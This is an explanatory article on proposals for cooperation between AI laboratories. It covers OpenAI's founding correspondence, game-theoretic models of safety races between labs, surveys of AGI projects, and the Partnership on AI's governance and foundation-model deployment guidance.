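# Cooperation between AI laboratories: the mechanisms proposed when few led the field, and what became of them

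## The few laboratories of the mid-2010s and the race they feared

Cooperation between AI laboratories means any arrangement in which organisations competing to build advanced artificial intelligence agree to restrain themselves or help one another for the sake of safety. A laboratory, or lab, is an organisation (or a division of a company) that develops the most capable AI systems of its day. Between about 2014 and 2020, people in and around the leading labs proposed many such arrangements, ranging from a common forum and shared safety research to one lab's written promise to stop competing with a rival and help it instead. Most date from years when the field looked small and people thought perhaps half a dozen labs might matter.

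The race was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI, a lab founded in San Francisco in December 2015, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition comes from its Charter, the statement of principles it published in April 2018, and OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) repeats it. A draft of the Charter from the week before publication had "creative work" where the final text has "work". Others define AGI differently. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, told a court in 2026 that AGI is AI "as smart as any human", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). If a lab promises to do something once a rival comes close to AGI, the definition determines when the promise takes effect.

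The race these people feared is a competition in which each lab gains by being first and so has a reason to put less effort into safety. Suppose two labs are about level, and each could test its system for another six months before releasing it. If only one waits, it risks losing customers, investors and influence over how the technology spreads to the other. But everyone, including the rival, benefits from the lower chance of disaster. So each lab tests less than it would if it were alone, even if neither is reckless and both would prefer that both waited. The argument also exists as a formal model, in which the number of competitors matters.

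The temptation grows with how much a lab stands to gain by being first. According to AP, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead. Musk's lawyers were paying him as an expert witness, but OpenAI's founders had believed much the same a decade earlier. Distrust can also make labs hurry. If a lab's leaders think a rival would misuse AGI, they can see moving fast as the safe choice, and the rival can reason the same way about them.

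### Who was in the field

The few-labs assumption is the belief, common from about 2014 to 2018, that AGI would come from one of a handful of known labs. People watched DeepMind most closely, a London company led by Demis Hassabis that Google had bought in 2014. Google also had a second group, Google Brain, in California. OpenAI was the newest of the labs. Facebook ran Facebook AI Research (FAIR), Microsoft and IBM had large, long-established research divisions, and the Chinese search company Baidu had labs in Beijing and Silicon Valley.

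OpenAI was also tiny. It reported 52 employees in its tax return for 2016 and 99 in the next, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, its research director, put the staff at 55 in a July 2017 memo to Musk. (American non-profits report everyone they employed at any point in the year, which may explain why the second tax figure is higher.) The memo, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, also compares the labs by their number of GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks. OpenAI had 600, and Sutskever guessed that Google Brain had around 100,000 and FAIR 15,000 to 20,000. He thought DeepMind allotted 50 to each researcher for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program.

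Those are an outsider's guesses, and Sutskever was asking for money when he made them, so the gap may be somewhat inflated, but other figures also suggest one. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, estimated in January 2018 that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing. OpenAI's revenue that year, mostly donations, was about $13 million. Karpathy also relayed a count of papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had 20 to 30 each. He called this an imperfect measure, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, replied that OpenAI did not encourage its people to write papers anyway.

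In June 2017, Sutskever gave Musk a technical reason why the field would stay small. Large clusters of machines used to let a lab run more experiments at once, and a university group could manage with fewer. Recent work had made it possible to use hundreds of processors on a single experiment, so the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown ten- to a hundredfold. On this view, universities were dropping out and the firms with large clusters would remain.

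The same correspondence gives reasons to doubt the assumption. Sutskever thought AGI might ultimately need less than $10 billion of hardware, a sum many large companies and governments could raise if they came to believe in the goal. Karpathy added that anyone could copy a published advance in algorithms almost immediately. If both were right, the field was small mainly because few rich organisations had yet decided to enter it, and several later did. The founders partly recognised this. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plans for AI, commenting that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and Brockman agreed completely.

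### A small circle without much trust

The leaders of these labs knew one another, or at least knew one another's staff. Sutskever had come to OpenAI from Google (Fortune, 2015). In a February 2016 memo to Musk about pay, Brockman wrote that one founding researcher had turned down about $1.25 million a year from FAIR, that another had an offer from DeepMind, and that OpenAI was about to interview a Google Brain scientist whom he considered one of the two best it did not yet have.

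Hassabis wrote to Musk in January 2016 to object to OpenAI's plan to publish its work freely, which he called "actually very dangerous", according to trial exhibits reported by The Verge. That spring Google's policy staff asked to speak with Brockman. They apparently feared that OpenAI would persuade the public that keeping AI proprietary was wrong, and Brockman planned to tell them that he had no such aim. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump, and had acknowledged this in its papers.

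So the labs had channels through which they could have cooperated, and rivals could contact each other directly, but there was little trust between them. Musk has testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called him a "speciesist", as Roytburg (2026) reported from the courtroom in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. This is Musk's account of a private conversation, but his emails from the time clearly show how he felt. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news, because he believed its philosophy was that one mind should rule the world.

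Two years later Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk who afterwards sat on OpenAI's board, urged him to find some way to slow Hassabis down, because she thought a good future was very unlikely otherwise. Musk replied that he doubted he could do so meaningfully. Zilis had no agreement with DeepMind in mind, unlike those who later proposed that laboratories slow down together.

OpenAI's founders were also suspicious of one another. In September 2017, while they were negotiating over a for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, but that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator too. In the same message they told Sam Altman, the fourth party to the talks, that they could not fully trust his judgement. The founders of a single non-profit with a shared mission were struggling to agree on who could safely hold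 power over AGI. Any arrangement between rival companies would have to settle the same question among people who knew each other less well.

### Two motives for founding OpenAI

OpenAI began with an email from Altman, then head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had concluded that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and wrote that he would therefore rather "someone other than Google" developed it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would support all regulation, with its technology belonging to the world through some kind of non-profit. A month later he added that safety should be a first-class requirement.

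Altman reasoned that since nobody could stop AI from being developed, someone better should win the race. He did not consider whether the existing developers might agree on terms. In effect, he proposed to counter a dangerous leader by adding another competitor. Brockman later gave a reason why this could make the world safer, telling Musk in March 2016 that if many parties have AI of about the same strength, they can keep any one bad actor in check. This argument for a balance of power has some force if the danger lies in one owner's intentions. But a balance of power does much less to prevent accidents, which become more likely when several labs are in a hurry.

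OpenAI's founders also expressed an apparently sincere wish to cooperate. In November 2015 Brockman told Musk that he hoped OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group, looking to collaborate widely", and would shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any particular company. OpenAI took the same tone in its launch announcement of 11 December (OpenAI, 2015), saying that its researchers would publish their work and that it would share any patents with the world and "freely collaborate" with other institutions. The announcement does not present Google or DeepMind as rivals.

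On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the project. He asked to raise every salary by $100,000 to $200,000. The emails do not confirm what DeepMind intended. That afternoon, Musk welcomed the new staff and told them that organisations they knew well had them outmanned and outgunned "by a ridiculous margin". The founders had planned to raise $100 million, but they announced $1 billion because Musk did not want to look hopeless beside Google's and Facebook's spending. According to OpenAI (2024), the non-profit went on to collect less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors.

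Openness served both motives. When Hassabis's objection reached the founders, Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer, but that for now sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed. One public version of the launch text had already hinted at such a reservation. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the text with the hope that AI would be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", whereas the version on OpenAI's own website has only "as possible".

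Most of the emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The record is selective, because the two sides chose what to show, OpenAI published some of the messages itself, and parts remain blacked out. Still, the founders wrote the emails years before the lawsuit, which makes them more reliable. Both Altman and Musk wrote of wanting to beat Google, so neither side can have made it up about the other. The wish to collaborate is harder to judge, since the best evidence for it is a press release and a private note about what the press release should convey. Brockman did give practical reasons for collaborating (he thought it the best way to become a leading institution), which suggests that he meant it, at least as long as it helped OpenAI grow.

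The two motives could coexist while OpenAI was small, but to counterbalance Google it had to come close to matching it. In December 2016 Musk wrote to colleagues at Neuralink, another of his companies, that OpenAI was not on a path to catch up with DeepMind and that making it a non-profit might have been a mistake, because the sense of urgency was lower. On 31 January 2018 he told the other founders that they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". Brockman agreed that OpenAI had to change course and proposed a major expansion, but insisted in the same reply that it must not be willing "to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Musk left the board in February. The Charter, published on 9 April, combined an ambition to stay at the front of the field with a promise to give way to a suitable rival.

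### The mechanisms by date

- June 2016: joint safety research, such as a paper on accident risks by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities; from 2025 labs also tested one another's models.
- September 2016: the Partnership on AI, a common forum that the large technology companies founded.
- January 2017: common principles, above all the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers and lab leaders signed.
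- April 2018: the stop-and-assist clause, in which OpenAI promised to drop out of the race against a rival close to AGI and help it instead, provided the rival had good values and took safety seriously.
- March 2019 and 2020: promises to share profits, first OpenAI's cap on its investors' returns and then the windfall clause, a proposed pledge to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI.
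- From 2023: written company policies on slowing down or pausing, some of them conditional pledges, which bind a lab only if its competitors hold back too.

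## Why having few competitors seemed to make cooperation possible

Suppose several labs want to agree not to release any system above a certain level of capability until it has passed a common set of tests. They have to settle the terms, check that everyone keeps to them, trust one another in the meantime, and have a way to respond if a member cheats. Each of these gets harder as the group grows.

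Two labs have one relationship to manage, five have ten, and twenty have 190. A single refusal may also be enough to prevent a deal, because the labs that restrain themselves lose ground to the one that doesn't. If each lab independently had a 90 per cent chance of signing, the chance that all of them signed would be 59 per cent with five labs and 12 per cent with twenty.

Labs in a small field can also monitor one another more easily. When they hire from the same pool of researchers and only a few of them own a large cluster of chips, a big project is hard to hide for long. Trust can grow too, because the same few people deal with each other repeatedly and build up a record of whether they keep their promises. The threat of retaliation is also a stronger deterrent. If one of two labs breaks a promise to hold back, the other can start racing again, and the first loses most of what it hoped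 to gain. In a group of twenty, a lab's managers can assume that somebody else will cheat anyway and that nobody will bother to retaliate against them.

Whether a small group does better depends on the task, however. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) summarises research on collective action, which has found that small groups often succeed where close contact discourages free-riding and makes compliance easy to check. Large groups often succeed where the work benefits from more total resources. By this logic, an agreement to slow down calls for few members, while joint safety research might gain from many.

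### A model of the race

Much of the later literature on what labs might do without an agreement goes back to a short model from October 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI succeeds equals its safety level, and if the AI fails, it causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much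 it minds the rival winning. At enmity 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose team A has capability 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A took full precautions, B could overtake it with any safety level below 0.7. B would then have up to a 70 per cent chance of success, whereas it would gain nothing if it let A win. A therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.3, where B would have to go below zero to overtake it. A then wins, with a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

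If enmity is 0.5, B gets half a point when A succeeds, so it has less reason to gamble. If A keeps its safety at 0.6, B can expect 0.3 from staying behind. To overtake A, B would have to drop its safety below 0.3, and its expected score would then also be below 0.3. A can therefore stay at 0.6, and the risk is 40 per cent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

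The expected risk, before anyone knows who will be ahead, is an average over all possible leads. If capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second best by an average of a third when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. At enmity 1, the expected risk is therefore 2/3 with two teams and 5/6 with five. At enmity 0.5, any lead of a half or more allows full safety, and the paper's formula gives an expected risk of 0.42 for two teams. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to this case and to two others, in which teams know only their own capability or know nobody's.

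| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

When everything is known and enmity is 1, going from two teams to five halves the chance of a good outcome, from a third to a sixth. That supports the preference for a small field. But five teams at enmity 0.5 run almost the same risk as two at enmity 1, so halving enmity offsets the effect of the three extra teams. A team with no rivals would have no reason to cut its precautions, so at enmity 1 most of the danger comes from adding a second team. On these numbers, two labs that loathe each other already face a two-thirds chance of a bad outcome.

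When teams know one another's capabilities, the number of teams matters only because a larger group is more likely to contain a close second, so adding a sixth team far behind the leaders doesn't change the risk. When teams know only their own capability, more teams can even reduce the risk, because the least capable teams take the most risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. For this to outweigh the extra competition, skill has to matter much more than haste. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities spread over a range of 4 instead of 1, the formula gives a risk of 4.7 per cent for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

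Armstrong and colleagues recommended reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. They also recommended encouraging teams to merge so that fewer would compete. OpenAI's later stop-and-assist clause would do some of both. It would reduce enmity because a lab that ends up helping the winner loses less by not winning, and it would reduce the number of competitors because that lab leaves the race.

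I would not rely on the exact percentages, because the trade-off the model assumes between caution and speed is not set by anything in the real world. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but a real lab in second place could cause one too. Most importantly, the teams make no agreements. Each chooses its precautions once, at a Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The model therefore measures how strong the temptation to cut precautions is when cooperation fails, but it does not show whether two labs would find it easier than five to make a promise and keep it.

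### When knowing more makes the race worse

In every column of the table, the teams that know nothing are the safest, even though being able to watch one another was supposed to be a benefit of a small field. A team that does not know where it stands sets its precautions for an average race. Cutting them slightly makes it a little more likely to win, but adds risk in all the cases where it would have won anyway. With two teams and enmity at 0.5, the better chance of winning never outweighs the added risk, so both keep full precautions. Once capabilities are public, the leader can see how close its rival is, and it has to cut its precautions whenever its lead is under a half, which happens in three races out of four.

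Armstrong and colleagues noticed that secrecy about capabilities may calm the race but can also get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. Labs can hold back if they know their rivals are keeping their word. But inspectors who check a lab's safety work are likely to learn how advanced its systems are, and if rivals find out, the competition sharpens.

### What makes cooperation pay

Six years later three researchers at OpenAI considered cooperation directly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated the temptation to cut back on safety as a collective action problem. They named five factors that make cooperation more likely:

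- High trust: each company is confident that the other will be careful. A company that explains how it tests its systems gives rivals some grounds for this.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful, for example because customers pay more for safe products.
- Low exposure: a careful company loses little if its rival turns out to be careless. Enmity makes this worse by raising the cost of losing.
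- Low advantage: a company gains little by being careless while its rival is careful, for example because courts would make it pay for the harm.
- Shared downside: both lose a lot if both are careless, as when regulators would fine them both.

The factors come from comparing a company's expected payoff from cooperating, which here means being careful, with its expected payoff from not cooperating. If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when p × a + (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c + (1 − p) × d. Here a is its payoff when both cooperate, b when only it does, c when only the rival does, and d when neither does.

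In an invented example, a company's payoff is 3 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only the company is careful, 4 if only its rival is, and 1 if neither is. Being careless then has an expected payoff one point higher than being careful, however much the company trusts its rival. If liability law lowers the payoff for exploiting a careful rival from 4 to 2, being careful has the higher expected payoff when p, the probability the company assigns to its rival being careful, is above one half. If fines also reduce the payoff for mutual carelessness from 1 to 0, any p above zero is enough.

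The comparison involves only two companies, and Askell and colleagues left the effect of "how many entities are developing AI" to later research. But if a single careless rival can make cooperation fail, extra competitors make trust harder to reach. A company with four rivals would have to be about 84 per cent sure that each will cooperate to be 50 per cent sure that all of them will. Liability, regulation and customers' preferences, however, change each company's payoffs separately, and can do so in an industry of any size.

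Other industries give this some support. Drug companies also profit from getting to market early, and Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible reason they do not race to the bottom on safety was regulation, liability and market pressure. They also compared self-regulation in the American nuclear industry and the chemical industry. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions. Neither this explanation nor the one for drug companies depends on the number of companies.

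They proposed four strategies:

- Promote accurate beliefs about risks and shared interests. Research on bias in criminal justice software had already persuaded many developers that careless work does harm.
- Collaborate on research, for example on data sets for safety work or on defences against faked media, within the limits of competition law.
- Open more of AI development to oversight, by inviting outside visitors into labs or paying people who find faults. A gradual exchange, in which each side reveals a little more as the other does, leaves less to gain by cheating at any one step.
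- Reward high standards of safety, for example by giving careful developers early access to the newest chips.

Much of this argument depends on the companies dealing with each other repeatedly, so that each has a reputation to protect and retaliation to fear. Askell and colleagues expected a real race to work like that, but they warned that very rapid progress would make it more like a single round, with less reason to cooperate. They also thought cooperation would be harder if the frontrunners were close together. They allowed that being first might not be worth much, because later entrants can often copy the leader's work, and that companies would then have less reason to race.

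### Race models of 2025 and 2026

Repeated dealings matter a great deal in the model that economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) present in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If two equally advanced firms have already gone as far as is safe, they do better jointly by advancing only as fast as safety does once racing carries a disaster risk of more than about 10 per cent a year. Either firm might still gain by racing ahead, so Fudenberg and Koh also worked out what firms would do if each followed its own interest. They would race if the risk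 were low and pace themselves if it were high, with a firm stopping to let safety or its rival catch up. At risks in between, either pattern can sustain itself, and the outcome may depend on what each firm expects of the other. The distrust among these labs' founders could matter most in that middle range.

If a firm in this model can hide its progress for a time before deployment, it can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes pacing harder to sustain. A firm that knows its rival's progress can use that knowledge to respond to cheating, which a small field was supposed to make easier. In the 2013 model, a team could use such knowledge only to decide how much caution to give up. The newer result holds for two firms, however, and it is unclear how much of it would hold for five.

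Other recent models have the same restriction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has two countries that can each race or join a moratorium, and according to its subtitle, self-interest could lead them to the moratorium. When the race ends safely, the loser still receives 1 minus the winner's advantage, so that advantage plays the same role as enmity in the older model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also has two identical players, and the first limitation it lists is that the real race may include private companies and smaller states.

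Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, varies the number of labs. Each lab in his model decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its systems more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but adds to a danger that all the labs share. Gan calculated how much of the danger a month's delay must remove before a lab would accept the delay. The figure is 5.0 per cent with two labs, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. It rises because each extra lab adds a rival whose prize can be won and reduces the share of the danger that each lab counts as its own.

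The resulting risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two labs, 75 with three and 81 with four or five. Gan fitted the model to the 75 per cent figure, which he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these are scenario numbers and not estimates. The effect of adding labs also depends on the assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, each may race less hard as the field grows, but the total risk still rose from one lab to five in every case he calculated.

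In the same scenario, a common rule on research spending would cut the risk with three labs to 6 per cent, while removing one lab would cut it only to 53 per cent. On these figures, having fewer competitors helps, but far less than an agreement that binds everyone. Gan also found that labs would break a voluntary promise to keep to the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. Conditional pledges are meant to address this by tying one lab's restraint to its rivals'.

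His result on openness is relevant to OpenAI's early plan to publish everything. If every lab published all its advances immediately, none could get ahead, and labs would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Publication delays and private research, both common in the labs of the 2010s, would weaken the effect, as would foreign rivals.

### How many projects there really were

Even in 2017 there was evidence against the assumption that only a few labs were competing. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 projects in 30 countries, based on a search of journals, conference proceedings and the web. Baum called the project count a lower bound.

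The update three years later listed 72 projects in 37 countries. The count rose mostly because Fitzgerald and colleagues had searched more widely. They found that 70 projects had been active in 2017, more than previously thought. Of those, 13 had since stopped and 57 were still active, and 15 new projects had appeared. The 2020 survey's publisher advised treating the new figure as a minimum.

Whether this refutes the assumption depends on how many of the projects could have won. The largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. The four largest in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss brain research projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. If a team far behind the leaders hardly affects their choices, as in the 2013 model when every team's capability is known, then dozens of small projects matter little. But staff numbers are a poor guide to how close a project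 is to the lead. Fitzgerald and colleagues warned that size might be a misleading measure of capability, and neither brain project went on to lead the race.

Baum was fairly hopeful about cooperation despite his long list of projects, because many of them shared staff or a parent organisation, most were in the United States or allied countries, and their stated goals overlapped. None of these reasons depends on the field being small, and neither do his worries that most projects did no work on safety and that companies might put profit first. He added that the six Chinese projects were all small, but that some belonged to large organisations with the resources to grow quickly.

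### The labs that came later

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Meta (called Facebook until 2021) had been in the field since the 2010s, but became a much more direct competitor when it released its first Llama language model in 2023. It set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In China, Zhipu was founded in 2019, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in 2023.

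In May 2023, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as examples of leading companies that aimed to build AGI. Gan reports that in September 2026 the White House obtained a voluntary safety accord from five leading American developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia. Three of the five developers were already in the field in 2016. The scenario from which Gan took his figures has only three companies at the frontier.

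The group of leading American labs grew, but it is still small enough for their heads to meet around one table. The Chinese labs are a larger change, because an agreement among American companies does not bind them.

The founders of both newcomers on the American list had once shared OpenAI's mission, then chose to compete with the company. The 2013 model treats enmity and the number of teams as separate quantities, but at least in Musk's case, distrust between former partners seems to have helped create a competitor.

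## The Partnership on AI as a meeting place for rival companies

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation in which competing technology companies meet academics and campaigners to work out good practice for artificial intelligence. The companies help pay for it and write its guidelines, and each decides which guidelines to follow. Joining requires no legally binding promise, according to The Verge's *US consortium for safe AI development welcomes Baidu as first Chinese member* (2018).

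Even so, such a body could affect a race. Staff who spend months drafting a testing standard with rival labs learn what those rivals consider careful, and may become more confident that they will act on it. But meetings can only raise trust, one of the five factors that Askell and colleagues named. They don't change the payoffs, so a forum works best where something else, such as law or customers, already makes caution nearly worthwhile.

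### The launch in 2016

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership in New York on 28 September 2016. Research scientists at the five companies had been talking for about a year and had begun to discuss a joint non-profit earlier in 2016, according to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* (2016). Two leaders of this group became interim co-chairs: Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The other company representatives were Yann LeCun of Facebook, Francesca Rossi of IBM, Ralf Herbrich of Amazon and Greg Corrado of Google (Conn, 2016).

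Sources differ on how many companies founded the Partnership on AI. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, counted five, treating DeepMind as part of Google. Suleyman (2016), in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, listed six, with DeepMind separate from Google. The Partnership's *Frequently Asked Questions* also lists six, but it combines Google and DeepMind and includes Apple. Apple was still in talks at the launch, when Horvitz described the company as enthusiastic (SiliconANGLE's *Tech giants form partnership to promote ethical AI development* (2016)), and it joined in January 2017, according to WARC, a marketing news service.

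The founders owned most of the labs that seemed important at the time. The main absentees were OpenAI and Baidu. Statt reported in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI* that the group had already begun talking to OpenAI, which later became a partner.

The founders published eight tenets about four months before the better-known Asilomar principles. The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* says members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" them. They include spreading the benefits of AI widely, listening to the public, committing to open research on AI's ethical and economic effects, and making AI systems understandable to people. The sixth covers privacy, human rights and making AI "robust, reliable, trustworthy". The eighth, which calls for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers, comes closest to addressing the race between labs.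 None mentions AGI or the speed of development, and a member could uphold all eight and still race to be first.

The founders also announced that the Partnership did not intend to lobby governments. eWeek's reporter added "for the moment at least", a caution that proved fair. Terah Lyons, its first executive director, told a committee of the US Congress on 18 April 2018 that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation but did intend to be a resource for policymakers (Lyons, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). By 2020 it was urging governments to create special visas for AI researchers, and in 2025 it helped draft the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. This was advice given openly, and perhaps not lobbying in the usual sense. The founders' statement applied only to the Partnership, and its member companies kept their own lobbyists, as Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership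 To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016) noted at the time.

### Who pays and who decides

Xconomy reported that Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" organisation and that the founders pledged an undisclosed sum to it for several years. They planned a board of ten, with one director from each of the five companies and five from universities and non-profits. When Apple joined in 2017, six non-profit directors joined the board with it, which left six directors from companies and six from non-profits. The bylaws require this balance, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Google and DeepMind share a seat, which rotates between them each year.

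Two further rules limit the funding companies' influence over the staff. Each for-profit partner contributes yearly to general running costs and cannot reserve its main contribution for a particular project. Directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide what an individual project concludes. For example, a company that disliked a draft recommendation on labelling AI-generated video could argue against it in a working group, but its director could not remove it.

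These rules make it harder for one company to dictate a finding, but they give no company a reason to act on a finding it dislikes, and they cannot stop staff from avoiding a subject on which the members are bound to disagree. In October 2020 Lyons told VentureBeat (2020) that the Partnership had produced no research on AI's role in concentrating power in the large technology companies, several of which funded the Partnership. She did not say that the members' money was the reason, and the Partnership had set up a project on sharing prosperity more widely. VentureBeat also found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders could not check how much a company had influenced it. The founders had promised at the launch to publish details of all discussions and meetings.

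### How a proposal became a guideline

The Partnership's 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models is its work most directly relevant to what the leading labs build. A foundation model is an AI system trained on a broad range of data that can serve many purposes, such as the language model behind a chatbot. The guidance came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, while several companies were hurrying to release competitors.

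The Partnership began consulting in April 2023. In meetings and workshops, its staff collected views from people at Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from research groups including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alan Turing Institute. They released a draft in London on 24 October 2023, a week before the British government's summit on AI safety, and invited public comments until 15 January 2024 (Partnership on AI (2023)). Commenters wanted more on companies other than the original developer, so the expanded version, the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), also covers firms that adapt a model, host it or build applications on it, with particular attention to open models.

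The main Western competitors of 2023 worked together on the drafting. Anthropic took part, although it does not appear in the Partnership's latest list of partners.

*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sorts models into three classes: specialised models such as music generators, general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and Claude, and "paradigm-shifting or frontier" models, which go well beyond the state of the art. If a model fits more than one class, its developer should choose the more capable one. The developer then picks one of four types of release, from fully open, where anyone can download the model, to closed development inside the company. For each combination of class and release type, the guidance lists a suggested minimum set of practices and recommendations that go further.

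Under the guidance, a company that wants to publish a music generator for anyone to download should at least test the model for new risks, have outsiders or staff try to make it misbehave, and have a process for deciding when not to release a model at all. These minimum steps also include publishing the model's "key ingredients", such as the computing power and type of data used, and paying the people who label its data more than a local living wage. Further recommendations include sharing security lessons across the industry. The guidance also warns that once a model is released, its developer cannot withdraw the systems that others have built with it.

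The definition of a frontier model has four tests. Three compare the model with current AI, and the fourth is whether users can have it carry out actions in the real world. A lab that leaps ahead of its rivals therefore clearly has a frontier model, but a rival that catches up six months later may be able to argue that its equally powerful system only matches the state of the art and belongs in the class below. Developers apply the tests themselves, and nobody checks their answers.

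Several board members from large companies praised the draft in the Partnership's announcement. Joelle Pineau of Meta called it one of the most comprehensive frameworks for building and releasing models openly, and Horvitz admired its depth and scope. Neither promised that their company would follow it. *Progress Through Partnership*, the Partnership's timeline of its first ten years, records the publication of the guidance but no lab that adopted it or held back a model because of it. A lab may have borrowed from it without saying so, and several published their own safety policies in the same period. But these companies were also making safety commitments to the White House in 2023, so it is hard to credit the guidance with any particular change.

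### Where companies did change something

The evidence is better for some of the Partnership's other recommendations, although most of it comes from the Partnership itself. In 2022 DeepMind adopted its advice on how to treat the workers who label and clean training data. The same year Meta cited the Partnership's norms for publishing research when it released OPT-175B, a large language model. Sixteen organisations, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and the BBC, reported in 2024 on how they had applied the Partnership's framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered. The Partnership also says that conversations between its members in 2019 led to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group working on ways to show where a picture or video came from.

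DeepMind's is probably the clearest change of conduct, because adopting rules on contractors requires a company to do something differently. Meta's citation is weaker evidence, because a company can cite a norm in support of a release it would have made anyway. A company loses little by taking any of these steps alone, since paying data workers better or labelling a synthetic image does not give a rival a six-month lead. The incentives in these cases already favoured cooperation, or nearly did. Nothing comparable happened where caution would have made a lab lose its position in the field.

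The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership launched in 2020, is a public collection of more than 1,000 reports of AI systems failing or doing harm, meant for researchers and developers. A company can look up how another's system went wrong without revealing anything about its own or giving up an advantage. The database also doesn't depend on the field being small, since more companies means more failures to learn from. It is less useful for revealing accidents that happen inside a lab before release, because nobody outside knows about them.

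### Growth and departures

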